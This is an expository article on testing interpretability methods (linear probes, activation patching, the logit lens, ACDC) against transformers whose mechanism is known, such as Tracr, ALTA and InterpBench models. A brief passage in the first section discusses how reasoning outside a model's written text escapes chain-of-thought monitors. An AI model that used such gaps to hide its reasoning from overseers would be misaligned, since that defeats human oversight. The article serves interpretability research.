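# Testing methods that detect algorithms in neural networks on models whose mechanism is known

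## Serial and parallel computation, and what it means to know a model's mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). Much of this work now concerns transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A recurring question is whether a transformer that solves a many-step problem goes through the steps, takes a shorter route, or adds up many rough rules. Researchers have several methods for telling these apart, but the methods can mislead. To find out when they do, researchers run them on models whose mechanism they know independently of those methods.

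A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a vector, called the residual stream, which it updates through L layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other positions (only earlier ones in a language model), and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The layer adds its output to the stream: hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ). After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token. One run through this whole process is called a forward pass.

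### How many steps fit into one pass

An attention head in layer 5 can use only what layers 1 to 4 have written. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, and that result is at another position, the second step must happen in a later layer. A model with L layers can therefore perform about L such dependent steps in one forward pass. Information from a later layer can reach an earlier one only when the model produces a token and then receives it as input, so a model that writes out its reasoning can complete a much longer chain of steps than its layer count would otherwise allow.

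The number of serial steps in a pass depends on what counts as a step. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a stricter measure from complexity theory. They count the gates on the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network, with at most two inputs per gate. By this measure, a pass through L layers over T tokens, with vectors of dimension D, has depth O(L(log T + log D)). Depth still grows in proportion to the number of layers, but each layer contains many elementary operations. Their upper bound is 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 11,662 for the 27B version. A step in the everyday sense, such as looking up who someone's brother is, may need many of these operations, so the layer remains the more practical unit.

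Standard models will still have this limit in the near future. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a closely related measure tracks layer count across models with downloadable weights, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. Designs that feed internal vectors back into the model instead of tokens could greatly increase this measure.

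### Adding eight numbers

A serial algorithm adds eight numbers one at a time, and each step needs the result of the step before. It makes seven additions in sequence, so its depth is 7. An associative scan adds the numbers in pairs, which gives four sums, then two, then one. It also makes seven additions, but its depth is about log₂(n) for n items, which is 3 here. A device that can take in all eight numbers at once can add them in a single wide step.

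| Way of adding | Depth for 8 numbers | Depth for 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 7 | 1,023 |
| In pairs | 3 | 10 |
| One wide step | 1 | 1 |

The pairwise sum and the wide step are both parallel algorithms. Their parts can run at the same time, and they need few layers even when the input is long. The wide step would take three levels under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' two-input rule, but attention can combine many inputs at once. A head that spreads its weight evenly over eight positions computes their average in one step. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses this to show that a single transformer layer can decide whether a row of bits contains an odd number of ones. Attention counts the ones, and the MLP takes the remainder after division by two.

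A network can also use heuristics, which are shallow rules that are often right but cover only some inputs. One rule might estimate the total from the largest numbers while another determines the last digit. Each rule is weak alone, but a network can add up the outputs of hundreds of them in a few layers. On inputs similar to its training data, the results may be hard to distinguish from arithmetic.

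The mechanism a model uses affects where it fails. A 32-layer model that takes one step per layer breaks down on chains much longer than 32 steps, while a parallel scan of that depth could in principle cover billions of items. A collection of heuristics has no such length limit, but fails on inputs its rules don't cover. The difference between serial and parallel computation also matters for safety. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that sufficiently long serial reasoning has to pass through the model's written text, where a monitor can read it, but their argument doesn't imply a comparable limit on parallel computation within a single pass.

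### Why the task does not settle the algorithm

Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of tasks defined as a series of steps, a transformer doesn't have to take the steps one at a time. They study semiautomata, machines with a finite set of states and a rule for moving from one to the next: qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where qₜ is the state and σₜ the input at time t. This rule describes a serial computation, which a transformer with T layers could carry out one transition per layer. But each input also defines a function from states to states, and applying two such functions in order gives another function from states to states. A transformer can therefore combine the functions for neighbouring inputs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only O(log T) layers for a sequence of length T. For many semiautomata, a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence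 is. A network could also memorise every possible input sequence, but it would have to be enormously wide.

Liu, Ash and colleagues found that shallow transformers trained in the ordinary way learned these shortcuts across a wide range of semiautomata. The learned shortcuts were brittle and performed poorly on sequence lengths absent from training.

Some problems do resist parallel solution. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem inherently serial if no circuits of polynomial width and polylogarithmic depth (depth that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size) can solve it. One example is predicting a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change by a simple local rule. The paper notes that this definition concerns the worst case, and that a parallel algorithm may handle most of the instances that come up. The theory also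 rests on unproved assumptions. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) reports that transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class that constant-depth circuits can handle. When the paper was written, nobody had proved without further assumptions that any polynomial-time problem lies outside TC⁰. Complexity theory can therefore establish limits on what a model of given depth can do in general, but finding out which algorithm a particular trained model runs requires looking inside it.

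### Linear probes and selectivity

The simplest way to look for a quantity in a model's activations is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many inputs, saves the vector h at a chosen layer and position, and fits a classifier softmax(Ah + b) to predict the quantity, such as the running total after three numbers. The model's weights stay fixed. High accuracy on new inputs means that the quantity can be decoded linearly from h.

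Part of that accuracy may come from what the probe itself learns. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe on this control task, which it could learn only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Linear probes scored 97.2 percent on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. MLP probes scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

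Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2 against 96.6) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). This matters for the serial question because anyone who claims that a quantity "appears at layer 4" is also comparing probes across layers, and ranking layers by raw accuracy can give the wrong order.

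The control has to suit the data, because in a chain of steps a probe can score well merely by detecting how far along the chain a vector comes from. The 2026 study *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* therefore uses two controls, one that gives each position a fixed random label and another that shuffles the true labels within each position. It scores probes by AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, and defines selectivity as the probe's score minus the control's. Against the shuffled labels, selectivity averaged 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

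Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48 percent on the random labels. Control tasks would therefore rank it as the least selective probe, but the study's other tests indicated the opposite. The model's vectors may contain the information needed to predict even random labels. Even a perfect probe with a perfect control would show only that information is present, not that the model uses it.

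### Activation patching

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the other prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves towards the first prompt's city, the activation carries information about the landmark, and the model uses that information.

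A common score is the normalised logit difference. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean input's answer minus that of the corrupted input's answer. Then, in the form that Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, use,

NLD = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

If LD is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted input and 2 after patching, the NLD is 6/8, or 0.75. A value of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values can fall outside this range. The choice of score also affects the findings. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and used a ratio to measure how strongly the last token of the sentence's subject stood out.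 The ratio was 4.33 when they scored by probability and 1.22 when they scored by logit difference.

A researcher can follow information through the network by patching at successive layers. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) explains how to interpret the results. If patching an altered word at layer 10 still restores the original answer, either the information has not yet left that position or the final position reads it directly from there at a later layer. If patching the final position at layer 10 restores the answer, all the relevant information about the word has already arrived there.

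The direction of the swap affects which components an experiment finds. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run, and noising does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that needs both A and B. Restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. Corrupting either A or B breaks the answer, so noising finds all three. If C needs only one of the two, noising A or B alone has no effect, and denoising works better. They connect the "both" case with a later head that depends on an earlier one, and the "either" case with parallel components such as backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Denoising alone can therefore miss links in a serial chain, and noising alone can miss parallel routes. In either direction, the result holds only for the kind of prompts in the experiment, and only for what differs between them.

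### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training and no second input. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate vector, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) W,

where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling and W its output matrix. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, found that in GPT-2 the resulting guesses often make sense in the middle layers and gradually approach the final prediction. If a model works in steps and keeps each intermediate result in the form of an output token, the lens should show the results appearing one after another.

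That condition may well not hold. The same post points out that a model could do the same computation while rotating its vectors at each layer, and the lens's output would then be meaningless. Real models come close to this. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the lens fails to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. In BLOOM and the small OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the input token. The lens can be biased even where its output looks reasonable. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured certain words by around 4 to 5 bits relative to the final output. The lens's failure to show an intermediate result is therefore poor evidence that the result is missing.

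To reduce the plain lens's bias, Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer to match the model's final output. It matches that output with much less bias, but this training target can be a drawback when looking for intermediate steps. Curth and colleagues preferred the plain lens because they wanted to know how close a layer is to a readable answer, rather than what its contents would become after further processing.

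### Automated circuit discovery

A circuit is the set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Researchers used to find circuits by hand, through repeated patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts with the whole network, represented as a graph, and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted input and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the resulting output distribution and the original model's. If the substitution raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The connections that remain form the circuit.

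Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the model's outputs when they replace everything outside it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a contest that measured faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. The contest used the *MIB* benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025). They found that the best methods for locating circuits were attribution methods, including fast approximations to patching, and methods that learn which parts to mask.

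A faithful circuit shows which connections suffice on the chosen prompts, but not what passes along them, so a long path through the graph need not be a chain of reasoning steps. ACDC's pruning rule also hides redundancy. When a model has two parallel routes that each suffice, removing one does not hurt performance, so ACDC discards it. The other route then becomes indispensable and stays, so the resulting circuit shows only one route.

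### Four kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is what researchers know about a mechanism independently of the method they are testing. They get it in four ways, which differ considerably in which of the method's mistakes they can reveal.

We can be most certain of a model's mechanism when someone has written it by hand. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its users know what each part computes and in which layer. A method is wrong if it reports a serial chain where the program has only a single parallel step, or if it misses a chain that the program contains. A method that gets compiled models right might not work as well on trained ones.

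Training can also enforce a mechanism. *InterpBench* (2024) trained transformers until swapping activations inside a planned circuit changed the output as the circuit predicts, and swapping activations outside it left the output unchanged. Testing a detection method on such models can reveal both the links it misses and the links it wrongly reports. The guarantee applies to the planned variables, though, and provides little information about how a component computes each of them. A component could still use a bundle of heuristics.

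A mechanism that earlier researchers inferred by reverse engineering is a much weaker standard to test against. Conmy and colleagues used circuits from previous studies as an answer key, and they describe the resulting measures as imperfect. On a GPT-2 Small task that involves completing a year so that it is later than a given one, their algorithm, ACDC, kept 68 of 32,000 connections, all of which earlier manual work had found. That is good evidence that ACDC reproduces what careful researchers find by patching. But if patching hides parallel backups, the manual and automatic circuits can both omit them, and comparing the two will not reveal the error.

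Most often, researchers know only the correct intermediate states of the task, such as the running totals in a sum or the board position in a game of Othello. They can use these states to check whether a probe reads the right values, and to test a detection method on an untrained network. A network with random weights has learned no algorithm, so if the method detects one there, the result comes from the inputs or from the method itself.

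This error occurs in practice. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into candidate features. The features' automatic interpretability scores were similar for trained and randomised transformers, and both were well above a chance-level control. Other methods do distinguish trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in random versions of three models and found none of 175 in two of them and 11 of 175 in the third.

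Researchers can know the correct intermediate states of a computation without knowing which algorithm a model uses. *Training a Transformer to Compose One Step Per Layer* (Brendan Long, 2026) describes two eight-layer transformers trained to combine six symmetries of a triangle. The order of the symmetries matters, so counting them is not enough, and Long knew the correct running result after every step. Both models answered almost perfectly. During training, Long scored model A on only the final answer at first and on the whole sequence later, while he scored model B on the whole sequence from the start.

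In model A, the logit lens showed the running results appearing in order, at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, though the second was only weakly detectable, at 26 percent against a chance level of 17 percent. In model B, no running result rose above chance before the final position, and the correct answer began to form at layer 3, too early for six dependent steps. Long then zeroed the residual stream at the layers where a serial algorithm would need each running result. This destroyed model A's accuracy, apart from some recovery at particular steps, and left model B's intact. The two models used different algorithms even though they had the same task, known states and score.

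Model B's actual method is less certain. Long believes it memorised a table of all 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. But an associative scan could combine six items in three rounds of pairing, which would also fit an answer that forms around layer 3. Long looked only for running results, and most of the partial products in such a scan are not running results. The lens could have missed those that are if the model stored them in a different basis. The early answer rules out the six-step chain but not the table or the scan. Li and colleagues describe signatures, the patterns of probe and patching results that a given algorithm should produce, and say that a match is "necessary, but not sufficient" for concluding that the model runs that algorithm.

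## Transformers compiled from written programs

The algorithm in a compiled transformer is known because a person wrote it as a program before the network existed. The usual language for these programs is RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Each RASP operation corresponds to a part of a transformer.

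A RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on), and builds new sequences of the same length. Elementwise operations, such as testing whether each token is an "x", treat every position separately, as an MLP does. `select` compares every position with every other and produces a grid of true and false values, which corresponds to an attention pattern. `aggregate` then averages the values at the selected positions, as an attention head would. To reverse a word, for example, a program selects for each position the one at the opposite end and aggregates the tokens. `selector_width` counts how many positions a `select` has picked out.

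Only `aggregate` moves information between positions, so a program with several dependent aggregations needs several layers, and the RASP compiler can calculate how many. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes it as a language that allows only parallelizable operations. To implement a serial chain, a programmer has to write out every step, up to a fixed maximum length.

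### From program to weights

RASP describes a transformer's information flow but doesn't supply its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that does. Their main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps.

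1. It traces the program into a graph. Here `tokens` leads to `is_x`, which leads to `frac_prevs`.
2. It lists the values each node can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
3. It translates each node on its own. Elementwise operations become MLPs, which act as lookup tables for categories and as piecewise linear approximations for numbers. Each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, so that the head divides its weight almost evenly among the selected positions and gives almost none to the rest.
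4. It assigns the pieces to layers, using the longest path from the input to each node, and then merges pieces that can run in parallel. The order is always correct, but the model may be deeper than necessary.
5. It gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them through the whole network.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled model has two layers and a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of these hold the input embeddings, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Suppose the input is x, a, c, x, after a beginning-of-sequence marker. The first attention sublayer does nothing and is there only because every layer has to start with one. The first MLP writes a 1 into `is_x` at both x's. The second attention sublayer averages `is_x` over the positions so far and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into `frac_prevs`.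 The last MLP does nothing, and the output layer reads `frac_prevs`.

Some methods could give misleading results even on this small model. A linear probe for `is_x` would succeed on the input vectors, before the MLP has computed the variable, because the input embedding already has a dimension that is 1 wherever the token is an "x". Patching would give the right answer, because after the first MLP, changing `is_x` changes the output and changing the embedding dimension doesn't. The logit lens would miss `is_x`, because the output layer reads only `frac_prevs`. The compiler guarantees the model's mechanism, but not that it is the shortest one for the task. Here, a head could average the embedding dimension directly, without computing `is_x` first.

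### Two programs for parity

A function with two known mechanisms, one serial and one parallel, helps test whether a method can tell the two kinds of computation apart. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) supplies such a pair for parity, which is whether the number of ones in a row of bits is odd. The main differences from Tracr are that ALTA's compiler can express loops, by using the same weights in every layer, and that it represents each MLP as a short list of if-then rules instead of a table of every combination of variables.

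Their sequential program keeps a parity bit and a "done" flag at each position. At the start, each parity bit is just the input bit, and only the first position is done. In every layer, each unfinished position looks at its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done, the position replaces its own bit with the exclusive-or of the two (1 if they differ, 0 if they match) and becomes done as well. For the input 1001, the parity bits develop as follows, with each newly finished value in bold:

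| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |

The last position ends at 0, since the number of ones is even. An input of N bits takes N − 1 layers.

The counting program needs one layer, like the parity shortcut that Liu, Ash and colleagues describe. It puts a start token before the input, and an attention head spreads its weight evenly over the start token and all the ones. With n ones, the start token's share is 1/(1 + n), which is 1/3 for 1001. The MLP computes the reciprocal of this share, subtracts 1 to get n = 2, and takes the remainder after division by 2. The counting program writes the parity of the whole input at every position, while the sequential program writes the running parity, so their outputs are guaranteed to match only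 at the last position.

The sequential program is deep but needs only 7 rules if it finds its neighbours by relative position. The counting program is shallow but needs a rule for every possible count. It needs 31 rules for Shaw and colleagues' training inputs, which had at most 20 ones.

Shaw and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on parity to see which program they would resemble. The models had 8 or 40 layers, with and without shared weights, and all of them were perfect on inputs of up to 20 bits. On inputs with more than 20 ones, every version scored between 48 and 52 percent, no better than guessing. Versions with relative positions reached 54 to 65 percent on inputs longer than 20 bits, but only because some of those inputs contain a number of ones seen in training. The counting program fails in the same way without the rules that the training data never uses. The sequential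 program with relative positions would have generalised, and a network can learn its steps. When they trained the MLP on that program's intermediate states and compiled the remaining weights, the model scored 100 percent on inputs of up to 40 bits.

Training on answers alone therefore seems to favour the mechanism with fewer layers over the one with fewer rules. The evidence makes counting likely, but because it is behavioural, it can't show how a trained model gets from the count to the parity. Shaw and colleagues mention another algorithm that also begins with a count but replaces the modulo operation with heads that attend separately to even and odd positions. A model using that algorithm might well fail on the same inputs.

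### What each method should show

Shaw and colleagues used these programs to study what transformers can express and learn, and they mention testing interpretability tools only as a possible further use. The predictions below therefore come from the program code, not from measurements. They assume random input bits. They also assume that the counting model has as many layers as the sequential one, with idle layers before a final counting layer, so that the number of layers doesn't reveal which algorithm a model uses.

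| Method | Sequential program | Counting program |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the running parity at bit t | At chance until layer t − 1, then perfect | At chance at every layer, except at the first and last bits |
| Probe for the number of ones | Weak at every position | Strong in the last layer, between attention and MLP |
| Patching, for inputs that differ in the first bit | The effect moves one position to the right per layer | The effect goes from the first position to the last in one layer |
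| Logit lens at the last bit | The last input bit, then the answer | "Even", then the answer |

In the sequential program, patching should produce a clean diagonal. After layer 2, only the third position matters to the rest of the computation, because the fourth position reads it next. The first two positions also hold running parities, which a probe would decode perfectly, but patching them at that point would change nothing.

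In the sequential program, the last position holds only its own input bit until the final layer, when the answer appears. Neither the logit lens nor a probe would show any build-up there. The counting program would look much the same, so a researcher who examined only the last position could easily mistake seven dependent steps for a single parallel one. The lens does show the chain at the earlier positions, because this program keeps its running result in the variable that the output layer reads. If the programmer had used a separate variable for the running parity and copied it to the output at the end, the lens would have missed every intermediate step, as it misses `is_x`.

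Probes can also miss information in the counting program. Between the attention and the MLP, the model stores the number of ones, n, as 1/(1 + n), which fully determines the parity. A linear probe for parity can only place a cut-off on that value, but odd and even counts alternate, so no cut-off separates them. For eight random bits, the best cut-off is right for 163 of the 256 possible inputs, or 64 percent. The score is low because the probe can't do the last step itself, so it is weak evidence of how far the model has got.

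### Circuit discovery on compiled models

Most measurements on compiled models concern circuits. Conmy and colleagues ran their pruning algorithm, ACDC, on two Tracr models: the "x" counter described above and a three-layer model that reverses a list. The true circuits have 10 and 15 connections, respectively. They scored ACDC by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if the method perfectly separates the circuit's connections from all others and about 0.5 if it does no better than chance. They ran ACDC with activations from corrupted inputs, as usual, and also with zeros instead of those activations.

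| Model and task | AUC with corrupted inputs | AUC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| GPT-2 Small, naming the indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| GPT-2 Small, completing a year | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Small trained model, completing code documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |

ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros. On the three trained models, it did worse with zeros than with activations from corrupted inputs. This is probably because Tracr reserves separate dimensions for each variable and leaves them at zero until a layer writes to them, so a zero means that nothing has been written. Zero has no such meaning in a trained network. Tuning ACDC on compiled models would therefore have led to the worse setting for GPT-2.

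The same experiment exposed a problem with corrupted inputs. Some parts of a Tracr model depend only on position, so their activations are the same on the original and corrupted inputs if only the tokens differ. Swapping identical activations has no effect, so ACDC discards these parts. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position embeddings of the corrupted inputs to recover these parts. In a trained model, where nobody knows the true circuit, such an omission could easily go unnoticed.

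*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) introduced a later method that learns which connections to keep, and it also recovered both circuits perfectly. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) used the two Tracr models to check three statistical tests for circuits. The tests check whether a circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it leaves nothing useful behind, and whether all its connections are necessary. Both Tracr circuits passed all three tests. Of four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers, one passed two tests, one passed a single test, and the two from GPT-2 Small passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the year-completion circuit without making it less faithful. The Tracr results show that a circuit can pass these tests, so the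 GPT-2 failures can't be explained by the tests being impossible to pass.

None of these experiments tested whether a method can tell a serial program from a parallel one. The field also keeps reusing two small programs, which are a narrow basis for any conclusion. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) tried to produce more programs by having language models write them in RASP. They accepted a program only if it ran, matched a hand-written Python function on 1,000 inputs, passed Tracr's validator, compiled into transformer weights, and still gave the right outputs on those inputs after compilation. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models they tried, got 57 of 101 programs right with 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts at each, but it solved 96 percent of the same tasks in Python. It succeeded mostly on the easier programs, and Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing ones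 by hand. The finished set has 121 programs, most with 3 to 10 RASP operations and the longest with 43.

### Compressing a compiled model

Tracr models are easy to read because each variable has its own direction, but trained networks seem to store many features in overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. To produce this overlap in Tracr models, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix W that compresses the residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number d, and applied it wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. They froze all the other weights. The training loss penalised differences from the original model in both the final output and the output of every layer.

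Lindner and colleagues compressed the "x" counter from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss in performance. Because they knew what each original dimension meant, they could examine how a version with 8 dimensions stored it. The variables that the computation needs, such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept dimensions of their own. The model dropped the dimensions for the tokens a, b and c, which don't affect the answer, and stored the position indices in overlapping directions. This agreed with earlier work on much simpler networks. `is_x` and the embedding dimension for "x", which carry nearly the same information, also came to share part of the space, which the earlier work had not covered. A method that looks for one of them would then pick up some of the other.

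The second case is a bigger problem for building realistic models with a known mechanism. Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts a list by computing each token's target position and then moving it there. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. They traced the difference to the target position, which the original stores as a category, with one dimension per position, and the compressed model appears to store as a single number. The order of the steps may well be unchanged, but the compiler's labels no longer describe exactly what the model stores. This happened even though training penalised every departure from the original layers and could change only W.

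### How far results on compiled models carry

The main objection to compiled models is that they differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and Thurnherr and Scheurer note that Tracr's weights are sparser and simpler than training is likely to produce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Tracr models often have more layers than they need, unusually large embeddings, and only all-or-nothing attention. Tracr also aligns its variables with individual dimensions, so a tool could succeed by reading single activations. Lindner and colleagues point out that rotating the residual stream would remove this advantage. Linear probes and whole-vector patching would work equally well after the rotation, so the objection applies less to them than to methods that examine single neurons.

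Trained transformers sometimes learn the written program. Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer to reproduce both the outputs and the attention patterns of a RASP program, and it reached 99.9 percent accuracy with attention that closely resembled the program's. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) recounts that the similarity varied across their comparisons of trained transformers with RASP programs, and that the match was only partial for reversing a list. The InterpBench researchers used another method to get more natural weights, strict interchange intervention training.

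Success on a compiled model shows only that a method works when every variable is clean and separate, and Lindner and colleagues advise treating it as a minimum requirement. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that failure is more informative, since a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's. The ACDC results complicate that argument, because with corrupted inputs ACDC failed on list reversal but did well on GPT-2, at least by the standard of earlier manual work. Lindner and colleagues had anticipated this possibility, writing that some methods might rely on features that only real models have.

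What a failure proves depends on the claim being tested. The "x" counter, however unnatural its weights, refutes the general rule that a model has not computed an intermediate result if the logit lens doesn't show one. But the lens could still usually find intermediate results in large trained models, and only evidence from trained models can settle whether it does.

Compiled models also leave out one of the most important mechanisms, components that only make a token slightly more likely. RASP can't express them because it describes exact algorithms with definite outputs, and ALTA has the same limitation. Circuits in real language models often consist of such components, and a network that adds up many weak heuristics would consist almost entirely of them. The parity programs can be used to test whether a method distinguishes a chain of steps from one wide step, but not whether it would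 misclassify a large collection of weak heuristics as either one.

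## Transformers trained to contain a planted circuit

Interchange intervention training is meant to combine the known mechanism of a compiled transformer with the more natural weights of a trained one. Researchers first choose a circuit, then use gradient descent to find weights that implement it. *InterpBench* introduced a stricter version of this training and used it to build 86 small transformers. Other groups have since used these models to test circuit discovery methods, automatic explanations and the faithfulness score itself.

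### Training a transformer to follow a program

The training involves two models. The high-level model, Mᴴ, is the program or circuit that the researchers want to plant. The low-level model, Mᴸ, is the transformer. The researchers decide in advance which attention head or MLP will hold each variable of the program. They then pick two inputs, a base b and a source s, and perform the same interchange intervention on both models, running each on b with one variable taken from s. The interchange loss penalises any difference between the two outputs, summed over many pairs of inputs:

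L(interchange) = Σ Loss( IntInv(Mᴴ, b, s, V), IntInv(Mᴸ, b, s, Π(V)) )

Here V is the variable, Π(V) is the part of the transformer that should hold it, and IntInv is a model's output after the swap.

One task in the benchmark is to compute the share of opening brackets so far minus the share of closing brackets. Suppose the plan assigns the opening share to one head and the closing share to a second. On the base input `(()(`, the shares at the last position are 3/4 and 1/4, so the answer is 1/2. On the source input `()))`, they are 1/4 and 3/4, so the answer is −1/2. If the first head's value on the base input is replaced with its value on the source input, the program outputs 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, which is wrong for both inputs. To match outputs like this one across many pairs, the transformer needs its first head to carry the share of opening brackets and a later component to subtract the second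 head's value from it.

When the program is a chain of steps, the swaps also enforce their order. Suppose the program computes A from the input, B from A, and the output from B, but the transformer computes A and B side by side, each directly from the input. If we run the transformer on b and take A from s, it holds A from s and B from b, and according to the program it should output the answer to s. If we run it on s and take B from b, it holds the same two values but should output the answer to b. A transformer whose output depends only on A and B can't give both answers, so the component that holds B has to read the one that holds A.

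### Components outside the plan

Training with the interchange loss swaps only the planned components, so it doesn't ensure that the output depends on them alone. *InterpBench* illustrates the problem with a model that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. Suppose, for instance, that the circuit's node holds 3x + 2, the other two hold x and −x, and the output is the sum of all three. The model always answers correctly, and swapping the circuit's node has the right effect, because the other two nodes cancel. But if x is 2 and we replace the node holding x with its value from a run where x was 5, the output changes from 8 to 11. A discovery method that reported this node would be marked wrong, even though the node does affect the transformer's output.

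The strict version therefore adds a strictness loss. It swaps a component V′ that holds no planned variable and penalises any departure from the correct output for the base input, y_b:

L(strictness) = Σ Loss( y_b, IntInv(Mᴸ, b, s, V′) )

The training also uses an ordinary loss on the model's answers, computed without any swap. When the researchers trained models without the strictness loss, the planned components still responded correctly to swaps, but several nodes outside the circuit had a clear effect on the output.

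The strictness loss has two gaps. First, a component outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output, because swapping that constant for an identical one changes nothing. Second, the researchers originally swapped only one such component at a time, so if two carried the same information, either could compensate when the other was swapped. To discourage this in the models they added later, they swapped a random subset of these components together, including each with 50 percent probability.

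### The 86 models

The researchers count 85 models that implement RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Each program step stays in the layer where Tracr put it, but the new transformers have up to four heads per layer, so some heads can be outside the circuit.

Two scores measure how well the training worked. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the transformer's output matches the program's after the same swap is made in the program and in a planned component of the transformer. The strict version is how often the transformer's output stays the same after a swap anywhere else. The 16 main models reached 100 percent on both scores on validation data, and nearly all of the 69 later ones reached at least 99.6 percent.

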